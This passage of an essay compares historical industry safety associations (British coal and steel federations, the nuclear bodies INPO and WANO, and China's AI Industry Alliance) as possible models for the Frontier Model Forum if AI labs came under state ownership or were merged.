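Competing companies might have been easier to hold to account than the Board. McLean says ministers thought that only Robens could shrink the coal industry without provoking huge strikes, and that Robens knew this. A government that depends on one producer will find it hard to punish it. The ministry responsible for the inspectors also protected the Board's prices. When a contractor offered to clear the remaining tips for a fifth of the Board's estimate if he could sell the coal in them, officials advised against it, partly because he would undercut the Board.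 The government then took £150,000 for the removal from the fund that the public had donated to the bereaved village. A later government returned the money in 1997.

Private ownership did not guarantee accountability either. An explosion killed 266 men at the privately owned Gresford colliery in 1934, and the courts imposed fines of £140 for poor record-keeping. The better protection is probably an inspector who does not answer to the same minister as the producer. Britain got one for mining when the Health and Safety Executive began work in 1975.

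A body like the Forum could have helped only if someone in it had thought of tips as dangerous. Checking them would not have taken much expertise. After the disaster, the Coal Board inspected all its own tips, and local councils arranged inspections of the private ones. Several tips showed signs of instability.

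## British steel: one federation and two nationalizations

Britain nationalized most of its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back to private investors in 1953, and nationalized it again in 1967. The steelmakers' trade association, the British Iron and Steel Federation, kept its members, staff and functions after the 1951 nationalization but closed three months after the 1967 one.

In 1951 the government bought the steel companies' shares but kept the companies separate. In 1967 it merged the fourteen largest into one corporation, as it had done with coal under the National Coal Board. This suggests that the merger, rather than state ownership alone, ended the Federation, but the politics of the two takeovers also differed.

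### What the Federation did

In 1934 the government gave steelmakers substantial protection from imports on condition that they form the Federation, according to the Modern Records Centre's *British Iron and Steel Federation (BISF) and associated bodies*. Its members were mostly small associations, often local, which ran the daily affairs of their own branches of the industry. A large central staff advised them on research, standards, training and exports, collected statistics, and dealt with the government.

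The Federation also bought raw materials for almost the whole industry through a trading company called the British Iron and Steel Corporation, which had no connection with the later state corporations. Grace's Guide dates the company to 1936 and records that within two years it was buying ore from Brazil and pig iron from India and the United States.

After the Second World War the Federation drew up the industry's development plan. Critics complained that the companies were slow to carry it out. George Strauss, the Labour minister who put the 1949 nationalization law into effect, said that between a third and a half of the £168 million of promised projects had not started by 1951. The Modern Records Centre says the industry completed nearly all of the plan over ten years, so both accounts could be right.

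### Shares instead of steelworks

The Iron and Steel Act 1949 set up the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain to own the industry. When the government nationalized coal, it had taken the mines away from the companies. But steel companies also built bridges and made chemicals and machinery, and separating the steelworks from the rest would have been difficult. The government therefore bought whole companies and let them keep their names, boards and managers.

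The shares changed hands on February 15, 1951. The Grace's Guide entry *Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain* lists 78 companies that the Corporation acquired directly, 12 subsidiaries of those companies, and two companies that it was still acquiring. About 2,000 smaller firms stayed private.

The Federation had tried to make the plan fail. Hansard (1950) records that on July 3, 1950, Strauss invited it to help set up the Corporation and suggest people from the industry to serve on it. The Federation put off its answer until July 18. Strauss later told the Commons that Steel House, the Federation's headquarters, had strongly discouraged leading figures in the industry from serving. He believed the steelmakers hoped to make the law unworkable by depriving the Corporation of anyone who understood steel.

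The boycott weakened the Corporation but did not stop it. A Labour MP, Jack Jones, said that the Corporation had started with the minimum number of members and that only two of them, both part-time, knew the industry. The company history *British Steel plc* concludes that the boycott left the initiative with the steelmasters.

Strauss recruited Steven Hardie, a rich businessman who supported Labour, as chairman. Conservatives resented Hardie for taking the job, and in February 1951 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, compared him to Krupp, the German arms manufacturer who had backed the Nazis.

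Hardie's main quarrel with the Federation was over raw materials. Steelworks were short of ore and scrap, and he thought the Federation's buying company was partly to blame. He wanted the Corporation to take it over, but the Federation bitterly opposed this, and he had to settle for some seats on its board.

The Corporation owned the largest steel companies, which were the Federation's most important members. It could presumably have replaced their directors and told the new ones to vote for a change, but according to Strauss, Hardie would not impose anything on the industry without the longest and fullest discussion. Strauss sometimes thought Hardie paid too much attention to steel leaders who were only trying to delay him.

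During nationalisation, the Federation still bought the ore, collected the figures and spoke for the steelmakers, so little changed for the companies' managers except who owned the shares. *Steel and the Nation* (Ashdown, 1962), a review of Duncan Burn's history of the industry, says that Steel House "operated the industry during nationalisation". That is an exaggeration, since the companies ran their own works and the government fixed maximum prices.

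### Why Hardie resigned

The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 and promised to return steel to private owners. On November 13 the new minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, ordered the Corporation to consult him before making any important change to the industry's finances or management.

Sandys later told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the Corporation had since sent him 18 proposals. He had approved 13, was still considering three, and had refused two. One of the refused proposals would have removed nine directors from two companies, Guest Keen and Baldwins and Guest Keen and Nettlefolds. The other would have made a mining company sell securities worth £19,000. He argued that neither was important enough to stop Hardie from doing his job.

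The count is less reassuring than Sandys made it sound because, as another Labour MP, Reginald Paget, pointed out, the Corporation was unlikely to send proposals it knew the minister would reject. Hardie's most important ideas are not on the list of refusals because they never got that far. In November he proposed again that the Corporation take over the Federation's buying company. Sandys asked him how the company was failing, and said he never got a proper answer. Hardie also wanted to organize the steel companies into groups, but did not want to commit himself to a plan before consulting them.

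The dispute came to a head when Sandys planned to raise steel prices by an average of £4 a ton. He explained that the industry's costs would rise by £75 million in a year, mostly because of imported materials, and that the higher prices would recover £56 million of that (Hansard, 1952). Hardie thought the industry was making enough profit to absorb more of the cost, and that cheap steel would help to keep other prices down. He resigned on February 22, 1952, three days before Sandys announced the increase.

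Sandys told the Commons that his only disagreement with the Corporation as a whole was over a subsidy for imported finished steel, and that Hardie had resigned because his colleagues outvoted him on prices. Hardie replied that on January 24 he had written to Sandys on behalf of a unanimous Corporation, with one member absent, to oppose any immediate price increase. When MPs asked whether this was true, Sandys would not give a direct answer or publish the letter. According to Hansard (1952), he said that Hardie had agreed to the increase at a meeting the evening before, later denied it, and finally reported that a majority of the Corporation accepted the increase.

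Most likely, Hardie had his colleagues' support in January and lost it in February. Sandys flatly denied putting pressure on them, and it is unclear whether he did. Labour also accused him of raising prices to increase the companies' profits and make them easier to sell. Strauss said he assumed the Federation had asked for the increases, but offered no evidence. Higher prices would have helped a sale, but they would also have been hard to avoid because the cost of imported ore and scrap had doubled.

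The price increase prompted Hardie to resign, but he also wrote in his letter that the November order and the minister's policy since then had prevented him from carrying out his duties. He had little left to do as chairman, since he could not reorganize the industry, replace its directors without permission or control its purchasing. The Federation had kept him from controlling the buying company while Labour was in power, and the minister who followed was in no hurry to change anything.

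### Back to private owners

The government published its plan in July 1952. The Ministry of Supply's *Iron and Steel Industry* (1952) lists the Federation among the bodies the government had consulted, along with the Corporation, the trade unions and steel users. The plan had two main parts. An agency appointed by the Treasury would take over the Corporation's shares and sell them, giving former shareholders priority where it could. A new Iron and Steel Board of up to 12 members would supervise the whole industry, including the firms that had never been nationalized.

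The Board could set maximum prices and stop a company from building a major plant that the Board thought would harm the industry's development. It was also supposed to review research, training, and arrangements for workers' safety, health and welfare. The plan let the industry keep importing its own raw materials, which was the Federation's most valuable function, and the Board could step in only if it thought the arrangements were inadequate.

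Sandys admitted in Hansard's *Iron and Steel Industry Government Policy* that his proposals resembled a scheme the Federation had worked out with the previous Labour government. So the steelmakers had objected much less to supervision than to losing their companies.

Parliament passed the plan in 1953, and the Corporation ceased to exist. The plan called for the agency's companies to operate, as far as possible, on the same terms as their private competitors. The agency eventually sold every company except the largest, Richard Thomas and Baldwins, which the state still owned in 1967. For those 14 years, a large state-owned steelmaker operated alongside private ones, while the Federation still bought the industry's ore and collected its statistics.

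### Fourteen companies become one

A Labour government with a much larger majority tried again after the 1966 election, this time to create one corporation rather than own a collection of separate companies. The Iron and Steel Act 1967 put the fourteen largest companies into the British Steel Corporation, which took over on July 28 with about 90 percent of the country's steelmaking capacity and some 268,500 employees. The Science Museum Group's *British Steel Corporation* lists Richard Thomas and Baldwins, which the state already owned, among the fourteen.

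The Act dissolved the public Iron and Steel Board, but the Federation, a private body, closed under an agreement with the new corporation. The minister of power, Richard Marsh, told the Commons on October 26 that the corporation had offered all the Federation's staff jobs on their existing terms, with their service counted as continuous. He said more than three-quarters had accepted within three days (Hansard 1967).

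The terms were good, as Marsh said. But the offers arrived on October 24 and the Federation was due to close on October 31, so the staff had a week to decide. A Conservative MP, Patrick Jenkin, complained that people who refused still did not know what compensation they would get. Some of those who accepted so quickly probably did so because their employer was about to close.

Most of the Federation's work seems to have moved to the corporation along with its staff. The corporation used most of the ore that the Federation's buying company had imported, so it had little reason to pay an outside body to order it. It could also get production figures for nine-tenths of the industry's capacity from its own works. The Federation's property took longer to sort out. The corporation and the private producers appointed a committee to sell the assets and divide the proceeds between them in agreed proportions.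 The committee held its last meeting in April 1973, according to the Modern Records Centre's *British Iron and Steel Federation Dissolution Committee*.

Before the Federation closed, about 140 of the companies that stayed private formed a replacement, the British Independent Steel Producers Association. They included small steelmakers and steel processors, and together they made up about 15 percent of the industry by a broader measure than steelmaking capacity. *History of British Steel*, a company history, adds that half of Britain's specialized steelmaking also stayed private, so not all of these companies were marginal.

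The Modern Records Centre's *UK Steel Association (UKSA)* describes the private firms and the corporation as both customers and competitors. A firm that rolled steel into bars might buy its unfinished steel from the corporation and then compete with it to sell the bars. Such a firm would not have wanted its main supplier to run the association that argued on its behalf about prices, or to see its figures before anyone else.

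Labs outside a partial merger would face much the same problem. If a government merged only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a national program, the other three members of the Frontier Model Forum might depend on the program for computing capacity or access to models while still competing with it. They would have good reason to compare safety practices in a body the program did not dominate.

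### The research association

The British Iron and Steel Research Association is this industry's closest counterpart to the Forum's technical work. Steel companies formed it in June 1944 and paid for it jointly. According to the Science Museum Group's *British Iron & Steel Research Association*, its council had 21 members approved by the Federation, nine by a professional body called the Iron and Steel Institute, and one chosen by the government's research department.

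Competition limited what the association could study. It largely had to stick to problems that most of the companies shared, because those were the only ones they would pay for jointly. Each company kept its more original research in its own laboratories to stay ahead of the others. The association still grew from ten employees to 600 by 1963, with its main laboratory in Sheffield and another in Swansea. It also got closer to commercial work by doing the early research on a project itself and then finishing it with one large steel company.

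The 1951 nationalization did not change this arrangement, because the companies still existed and could still pay. In 1967 the association's largest funders became a single organization, which absorbed it. Grace's Guide's *British Iron and Steel Research Association* records that it became the British Steel Corporation's Inter-Group Laboratories. The research associations that the Coal Board supported had stayed separate, but they also served outside industries such as tar distilling, whereas the steel association mainly served companies that now had the same owner.

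The laboratories and their staff therefore survived, but the association was no longer a place where separate companies jointly decided what to study. The private producers presumably lost their say over its research program too.

The Science Museum Group describes the association's work as research for steel production and does not mention a safety program. Government factory inspectors were responsible for safety in steelworks whoever owned them. The steel industry therefore offers useful evidence about what happens to shared research, statistics and purchasing, but little direct evidence about safety bodies.

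### Why the Federation survived in 1951 but not in 1967

The Federation's supporters could reasonably expect the 1951 nationalization not to last. Labour had won the 1950 election by only five seats, and the Conservatives were promising to reverse the takeover. In September 1950, according to a press report on Papers Past, Churchill brought a censure motion against it that would have brought down the government if it had passed. Spencer Summers, a Conservative MP and a director of one of the nationalized companies, told the Commons that he had stayed on because he believed there was "still time to right the wrong". Directors who shared this belief had good reason to keep the Federation going until the Conservatives returned to power.

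The most serious objection to the idea that merger made the difference is that the Corporation had only eight months under the government that created it. In that time Hardie got his people onto the board of the Federation's buying company and began planning to regroup the steelmakers. If Labour had won in 1951, he might have taken over the purchasing within a few years, and the regrouping might have turned into a merger by stages. The Federation's survival shows that a change of shareholder did not end it at once, but not what ten years of determined state ownership would have done.

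Richard Thomas and Baldwins is better evidence on that point. The state owned the company throughout the Federation's last 14 years, and the Federation kept operating during that time. But the state had no plans to use the company to reorganize the industry, and would have sold it if it could.

Political hostility does not explain why the Federation closed after the second nationalization, because hostility was worse in 1951, when the Federation survived. The steelmakers boycotted the Corporation that year, and the two parties exchanged insults about its chairman, Hardie. In 1967 the new corporation offered jobs to the Federation's staff and shared its assets with the private firms. Hostility may explain why Hardie got so little cooperation, but an association can evidently close on friendly terms.

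The Federation's hold on raw materials was a source of strength in 1951. Sandys called abolishing the common purchasing organization of a great industry a very important decision, and a Labour minister would have had to be careful too, because steelworks were already short of ore. The Federation's control over prices mattered less, since the government set maximum prices until 1953 and the Iron and Steel Board set them afterward. The Federation was still buying raw materials in 1967, but it closed anyway. Joint purchasing is useful to companies that would otherwise bid against each other, and most of the steel companies could no longer do so after the merger.

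The Forum could not rely on this kind of protection even if its members stayed separate. No lab gets its chips or electricity through the Forum, so a government that took over a lab could order it to leave without stopping its work. The Forum's confidential warnings would be harder to replace, but the effects of losing them would take longer to appear.

Merger is still the best explanation for the Federation's end, but a merger does not permanently rule out an association. The government sold British Steel in 1988 as a single company, still much larger than any of its British competitors. In 1993 it joined the private producers' association, which dropped "Independent" from its name and later became UK Steel. The Modern Records Centre says that years of reorganization had by then removed many of the tensions between British Steel and the smaller firms. Private ownership probably helped too,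 because the corporation had stayed out of the association for all 21 years of state ownership.

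## Nuclear power: a safety body with state-owned members

Private utilities and state-owned companies have belonged to the same nuclear safety associations for decades. The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and INPO's worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), dates from 1989. Both resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than the steel and coal owners' associations did, because they exist to improve safety and INPO is not allowed to lobby. Members send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants, a practice known as peer review, and governments own many of those plants outright.

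### Two accidents

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had made the same mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island about the incident.

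The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that a presidential commission recommended in October that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. INPO opened in December, but the utilities had started work on it before the commission made its recommendation. One of its founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, that many in the industry had recognized the need in April and May, according to the agency's transcript. The utilities probably also hoped that policing themselves would spare them stricter rules.

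In 1983, engineers testing a reactor in Soviet Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The operators of a reactor of the same type at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did not know this when it exploded in April 1986, even though the Soviet state owned both plants. Britain's Coal Board had the same trouble getting its memorandum on sliding tips to the people who needed it.

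WANO was created to spread such warnings. Delegates from 29 countries backed its charter in Moscow in May 1989, and its leading supporters included the chairman of Britain's state-owned electricity board and the Soviet minister of atomic energy. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told EPRI Journal in 2017 that the founding idea was that promptly reporting serious events could stop them happening again. WANO's first program shared information about events, and members must still report them according to set criteria. WANO now has about 130 members with some 460 reactors, and works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

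### What happens in a peer review

INPO and WANO run their reviews in much the same way:

1. WANO schedules a review of each plant about every four years, with a follow-up halfway through. INPO reviews US plants about every two years.
2. WANO appoints a team leader with senior plant experience and up to 25 professionals from other member companies. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2014), some must come from abroad, and WANO tries to include at least one reviewer from each regional centre.
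3. The team typically spends about two weeks on site. Reviewers watch crews at work, read technical documents, and check whether the plant has acted on WANO's reports about serious events elsewhere.
4. The team writes a report on the plant's strengths and the areas it should improve. WANO's *Peer review* describes the yardstick as "standards of excellence", which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum.
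5. WANO gives the plant a number that compares its safety with that of the rest of the world's industry. INPO uses a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 is best.
6. The company's chief executive receives the number in confidence.

WANO also reviews operators' headquarters about every six years, because decisions made there about money and staff can make a plant less safe. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, WANO has collected around 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter since it launched its enhanced monitoring system, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing.

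The reviewers also take home techniques they have seen elsewhere. By 2010 about 13,000 people had served on INPO's teams. The Forum's working groups let members hear how their rivals work, but nobody from Google goes into Anthropic to check whether its staff follow the procedures they describe.

### Pressure from executives, insurers and the regulator

Chief executives get bad news in person, and the executives of other utilities know about it. INPO's board, made up entirely of utility executives, can take formal action when a company responds badly or its plant keeps performing poorly. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

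The best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down in 1987 after learning that control room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its top management, and the company's president and chairman both left in 1988. INPO held the company's leaders responsible for the immediate danger, but it did not have to force anyone to act on it because the regulator had already closed the plant.

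A poor rating after a review can also raise a plant's insurance premium, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the rating when it sets premiums. The prospect of paying more than competitors may motivate a chief executive who does not mind embarrassment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant and INPO cannot, but INPO examines plants more closely. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The NRC has in effect given INPO some of its authority over training. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (Understanding Society, 2022) describes how the NRC also deferred to INPO on management and safety culture in the mid-1980s, partly because the industry resisted inspections of its management and partly because nobody could quantify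 good management.

That gives the government a strong reason to keep INPO, but it leaves the public dependent on reports it cannot read. The commission now plans to cut its inspections, and Nieh defends this by pointing to the industry's safety culture. The commission would then have fewer inspectors to notice if INPO's standards slipped.

US plants have improved a lot since 1979. A typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to almost none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These figures come from INPO's own president, and stricter federal rules and growing experience must account for some of the gains. But a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effect also credited it with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power.

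These figures partly explain the members' enthusiasm. A simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a safer plant usually earns more. AI labs don't always have that incentive, because a safety test that delays a release costs money even if it finds nothing.

### Members that belong to governments

State-owned companies have been in WANO from the start, and some governments own several members:

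| Operator | Owner | Body or regional centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | US federal government | INPO; WANO Atlanta |
| EDF | French state | WANO Paris |
| Rosenergoatom | Russian state, through Rosatom | WANO Moscow |
| China General Nuclear | Chinese state | WANO Paris |
| China National Nuclear Power | Chinese state, as majority owner | WANO Tokyo |
| Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | South Korean state, through its majority stake in the parent company | WANO Tokyo |

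State-owned companies help run WANO. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, executives of Rosenergoatom, EDF and China National Nuclear Power sit on its governing board with the head of INPO. The director of WANO's Tokyo centre, Kim Keeyoung, came from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sells electricity in the southeastern US, is the closest match for an American lab under state ownership. Like every other US nuclear utility, it belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the Atlanta Centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) lists it alongside private companies such as Duke Energy and Dominion. Although the federal government owns it, TVA needs licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is more independent than any regulator British coal had. In 1985 TVA shut down all five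 of its reactors over safety problems, and it needed the commission's approval to restart them.

The French state, which already held about 84 percent of EDF's shares, bought the rest in June 2023. The government then no longer had to consider minority shareholders, some of whom had objected when it made the company sell cheap power to competitors. EDF stayed a separate company with its own managers, and WANO's *Paris Centre* still lists it and its British subsidiary as members. The purchase was bound to have little effect on EDF's membership, since the company had also been wholly state-owned when WANO began and did not sell shares to the public until 2005.

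Japan's change was larger. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was private when its Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011, and a state-backed fund took a majority of its voting rights when it rescued the company the next year. TEPCO remains in WANO's Tokyo centre, and Tomoaki Kobayakawa, who became TEPCO's president in 2017, is also WANO's president. A private member can evidently come under state control and keep its place. But the Japanese government wanted TEPCO to pay compensation and clean up the plant, and had no reason to keep it away from foreign experts. A government that took over an AI lab to gain a military advantage would have a reason to keep the lab away from them.

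Airlines have a similar mixture of owners. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which airlines founded in 1945, has state-owned members such as Emirates and Ethiopian Airlines as well as private ones. Its members must pass regular safety audits, and IATA publishes a register of the airlines that have passed. Because airlines compete for the same passengers, IATA uses trained auditors instead of sending one airline's staff to inspect another. AI labs might find such auditors easier to accept than inspectors from a rival.

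IATA is also a trade association that lobbies for airlines, and lobbying can weaken a body's safety standards. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying had compromised its work on drilling safety. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could already meet. The US nuclear industry avoids this conflict by leaving lobbying to a separate body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The Forum does not lobby either.

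### What the reviewers missed

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick still held in the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years. INPO reviewed plants about every two years, so its teams had almost certainly visited while the hole was growing. Federal inspectors also worked at the plant full time.

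The next year, WANO wrote that investigations of recent serious events usually found that senior managers had missed or overlooked warning signs. It planned to have its review teams look more closely for over-confidence. This is hard for reviewers from the same industry, who may be confident about the same things.

Fukushima was a different sort of failure, in which the danger was outside what the inspectors examined, as with the tips at Aberfan. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the plant, far higher than its defenses, but the company delayed acting on this. WANO's reviews at the time concentrated on how well people ran a plant, so a well-run plant behind a low sea wall could get a good review.

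WANO responded by adding many of its current features. It shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four, started reviewing headquarters and introduced the confidential ratings. Prozesky also told EPRI Journal that people in the industry had noticed the regional centres delivering programs inconsistently, so the London office began checking them.

The unevenness matters most where one state-owned company dominates a region. The director of the Moscow centre, Vasily Aksenov, worked for Rosenergoatom and another Rosatom company before taking the job in 2015. After a 13-person team from his centre reviewed Rosatom's floating power plant, Rosatom announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it because the reports are confidential.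 Confidentiality helps plant staff speak freely, but it also lets the owner choose what to publicize.

### Ukraine and the Moscow centre

Ukraine's state-owned operator, Energoatom, had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since WANO began, but it was already leaving before the full-scale invasion. In October 2019 it signed an agreement with the Moscow and Paris centres for Paris to conduct all its peer reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports.

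Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and soon seized Energoatom's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. On March 31, WANO's governing board approved Energoatom's request to move the company and all its plants to WANO's Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chornobyl plant, which Russian troops had occupied for about five weeks, moved in July. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) cites the occupation and the Moscow centre's failure to condemn it as reasons. The plant stayed in WANO to keep learning from other operators.

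WANO tried to keep all its members. A board resolution in October 2022 called for unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia and promised that no member plant would become isolated. WANO demanded an end to the shelling around the plant without naming Russia as the attacker. Its chief executive said that WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review there immediately, but could not send a team until it was safe (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). While the plant was in danger, WANO could do little beyond issuing statements and supporting the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. Four years after the invasion, ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European regulators, were still condemning the seizure (*Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations*, 2026).

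Russia remains a member, and the Moscow centre still works with operators from other countries. In April 2026 it hosted staff from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus for a meeting on repair documents, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). WANO held together partly because Energoatom could leave the Moscow centre without leaving WANO. The Forum has no regional branches, so a member that no longer trusted another would have to stay silent or quit.

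### Would the same arrangement work for AI labs?

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees used INPO to argue that industry self-regulation can be remarkably effective. The title refers to nuclear operators' shared fear that an accident at one plant can ruin the others. Rees called INPO's approach "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold each other to a common standard. It seems to depend on three conditions, which AI labs meet to different degrees.

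Peer review requires separate operators, so that reviewers come from outside the plant's chain of command. State-owned operators can be separate, as in China, where state-owned nuclear companies belong to WANO individually, through different regional centres. If the US government owned OpenAI and Anthropic but kept them separate, the labs could still review each other, as long as the government let staff write frank reports.

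A national monopoly can still have peers abroad. EDF is the only company that runs nuclear power plants in France, and Energoatom is the only one in Ukraine. An American program that merged all the leading labs would have to find its peers in China, and neither government would be likely to let the other's experts in. The US Navy managed without an industry body by splitting authority internally. After it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, it gave independent groups power over technical standards and safety certification, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under the new system.

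Reviewers also have to be able to see how a plant works. Power reactors suit this because utilities mostly sell electricity in different places, and a rival gains little from learning how a plant schedules its maintenance. Nuclear weapons laboratories, whose work is secret, do not admit foreign reviewers. Rosatom runs both Russia's weapons complex and its power plants, but it can keep the two separate, so WANO's teams visit only the power plants.

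An AI lab cannot separate its work so neatly, because the same model may serve office workers and the armed forces. A review could still cover matters such as who can access a model's files, whether staff follow the lab's release procedure, and how the lab responds to a reported jailbreak. Letting rivals examine training methods would be much harder, since those details are valuable to competitors even if no government is involved. State control would probably narrow the review further, because the government could classify the model or what it is used for.

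The damage from an accident must also spread to the other operators. US companies largely stopped ordering reactors after Three Mile Island, and Germany decided to close all of its own after an accident in Japan. A serious AI accident might bring strict rules or a public backlash against every lab. But customers could also switch to a competitor they thought was safer, which would benefit the rivals of the lab that had the accident. Nobody can tell in advance which effect would be larger.

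The utilities in INPO had already lived through Three Mile Island, and the behavior of new nuclear companies suggests that the fear does not arise automatically. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several said they might join later, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's approach. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they haven't yet seen its benefits.

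State ownership could weaken the fear further. A private utility can go bankrupt after an accident, but a government can keep a lab open if it thinks it needs one. The Soviet authorities restarted Chernobyl's three surviving reactors because they needed the electricity, and the last of them ran until 2000. A government that believed it was in an AI race might also keep a lab running after an accident, and classify the report that the other labs needed to read.

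## China's AI Industry Alliance: safety commitments under state direction

Chinese AI companies make their safety promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and state-owned ones such as China Mobile. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the Alliance as its secretariat. WANO also has many state-owned members, but no government runs it.

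### The Alliance and its secretariat

CAICT helped found the Alliance in 2017, with guidance from several government departments. New America's *Translation* (2019) describes the members as a who's who of China's top technology firms and universities. In May 2019, the Alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge and invited public comment. The draft was fairly general and called for AI that was "secure/safe and controllable".

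Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the Alliance's secretary-general. This is roughly like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US office that tests models, supplying the Forum's staff and executive director.

CAICT also does work that the Forum leaves to governments. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, puts CAICT at the center of China's AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. Wei Kai, a CAICT official, is a vice-chair of a national standards group on AI safety that first met in March 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the police ministry. Companies that deal with the Alliance's secretariat therefore deal with people who help write the national rules.

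### The commitments of December 2024

Seventeen companies signed the first version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Two belonged to the state: China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. All of them made the same six promises:

- to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialized team and define "realistic" limits on risk;
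- to have experts attack each model before its release or update, in order to find its weaknesses;
- to protect training data against poisoning, and users' data against leaks;
- to monitor the hardware and software that models run on, and prepare for emergencies;
- to tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
- to research the dangers of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots.

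The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted that the alliance's commitments closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Both sets cover testing for severe threats, openness about what models can do, and in-house safety teams.

Signatories to the Seoul text promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. The Chinese text contains no such promise, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous, describe the danger in the documentation and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of the six commitments.

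The Chinese and Western texts may not be about quite the same thing. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it often covers control of what a model may tell the public. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the Alliance's commitments as an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policy documents have started to use *anquan* for existential risks as well.

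The Alliance's testing supports the more skeptical view, at least for its early years. CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), listed the Alliance's benchmark under content safety and the Forum under a separate heading for tests of dangerous capabilities. CAICT added a "frontier" category to the benchmark in 2025. It also tests whether coding models will help attackers, and Concordia AI reported that most of these coding models lacked sufficient safeguards. But CAICT ranked the risk of losing control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

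### The revision of July 2025

CAICT led the release of a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This version is the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions. It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, which includes sharing experience in identifying and controlling risks, and expands the sixth to cover the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

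The same edit removed the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The revised sixth commitment deals with people misusing AI and no longer mentions systems that escape control. The omission could be a drafting accident, but it fits the low priority that CAICT gave to loss of control later that year.

The companies that signed in 2024 launched the first version of the safety commitments in their own name. The members of CnAISDA launched the second, which states that CAICT is leading the work, and CAICT published it without a list of company signatories. The Chinese and English texts also differ in their intended audience. The Chinese text describes the commitments as key to winning the trust of society, while the English text says they help to win the trust of the international community.

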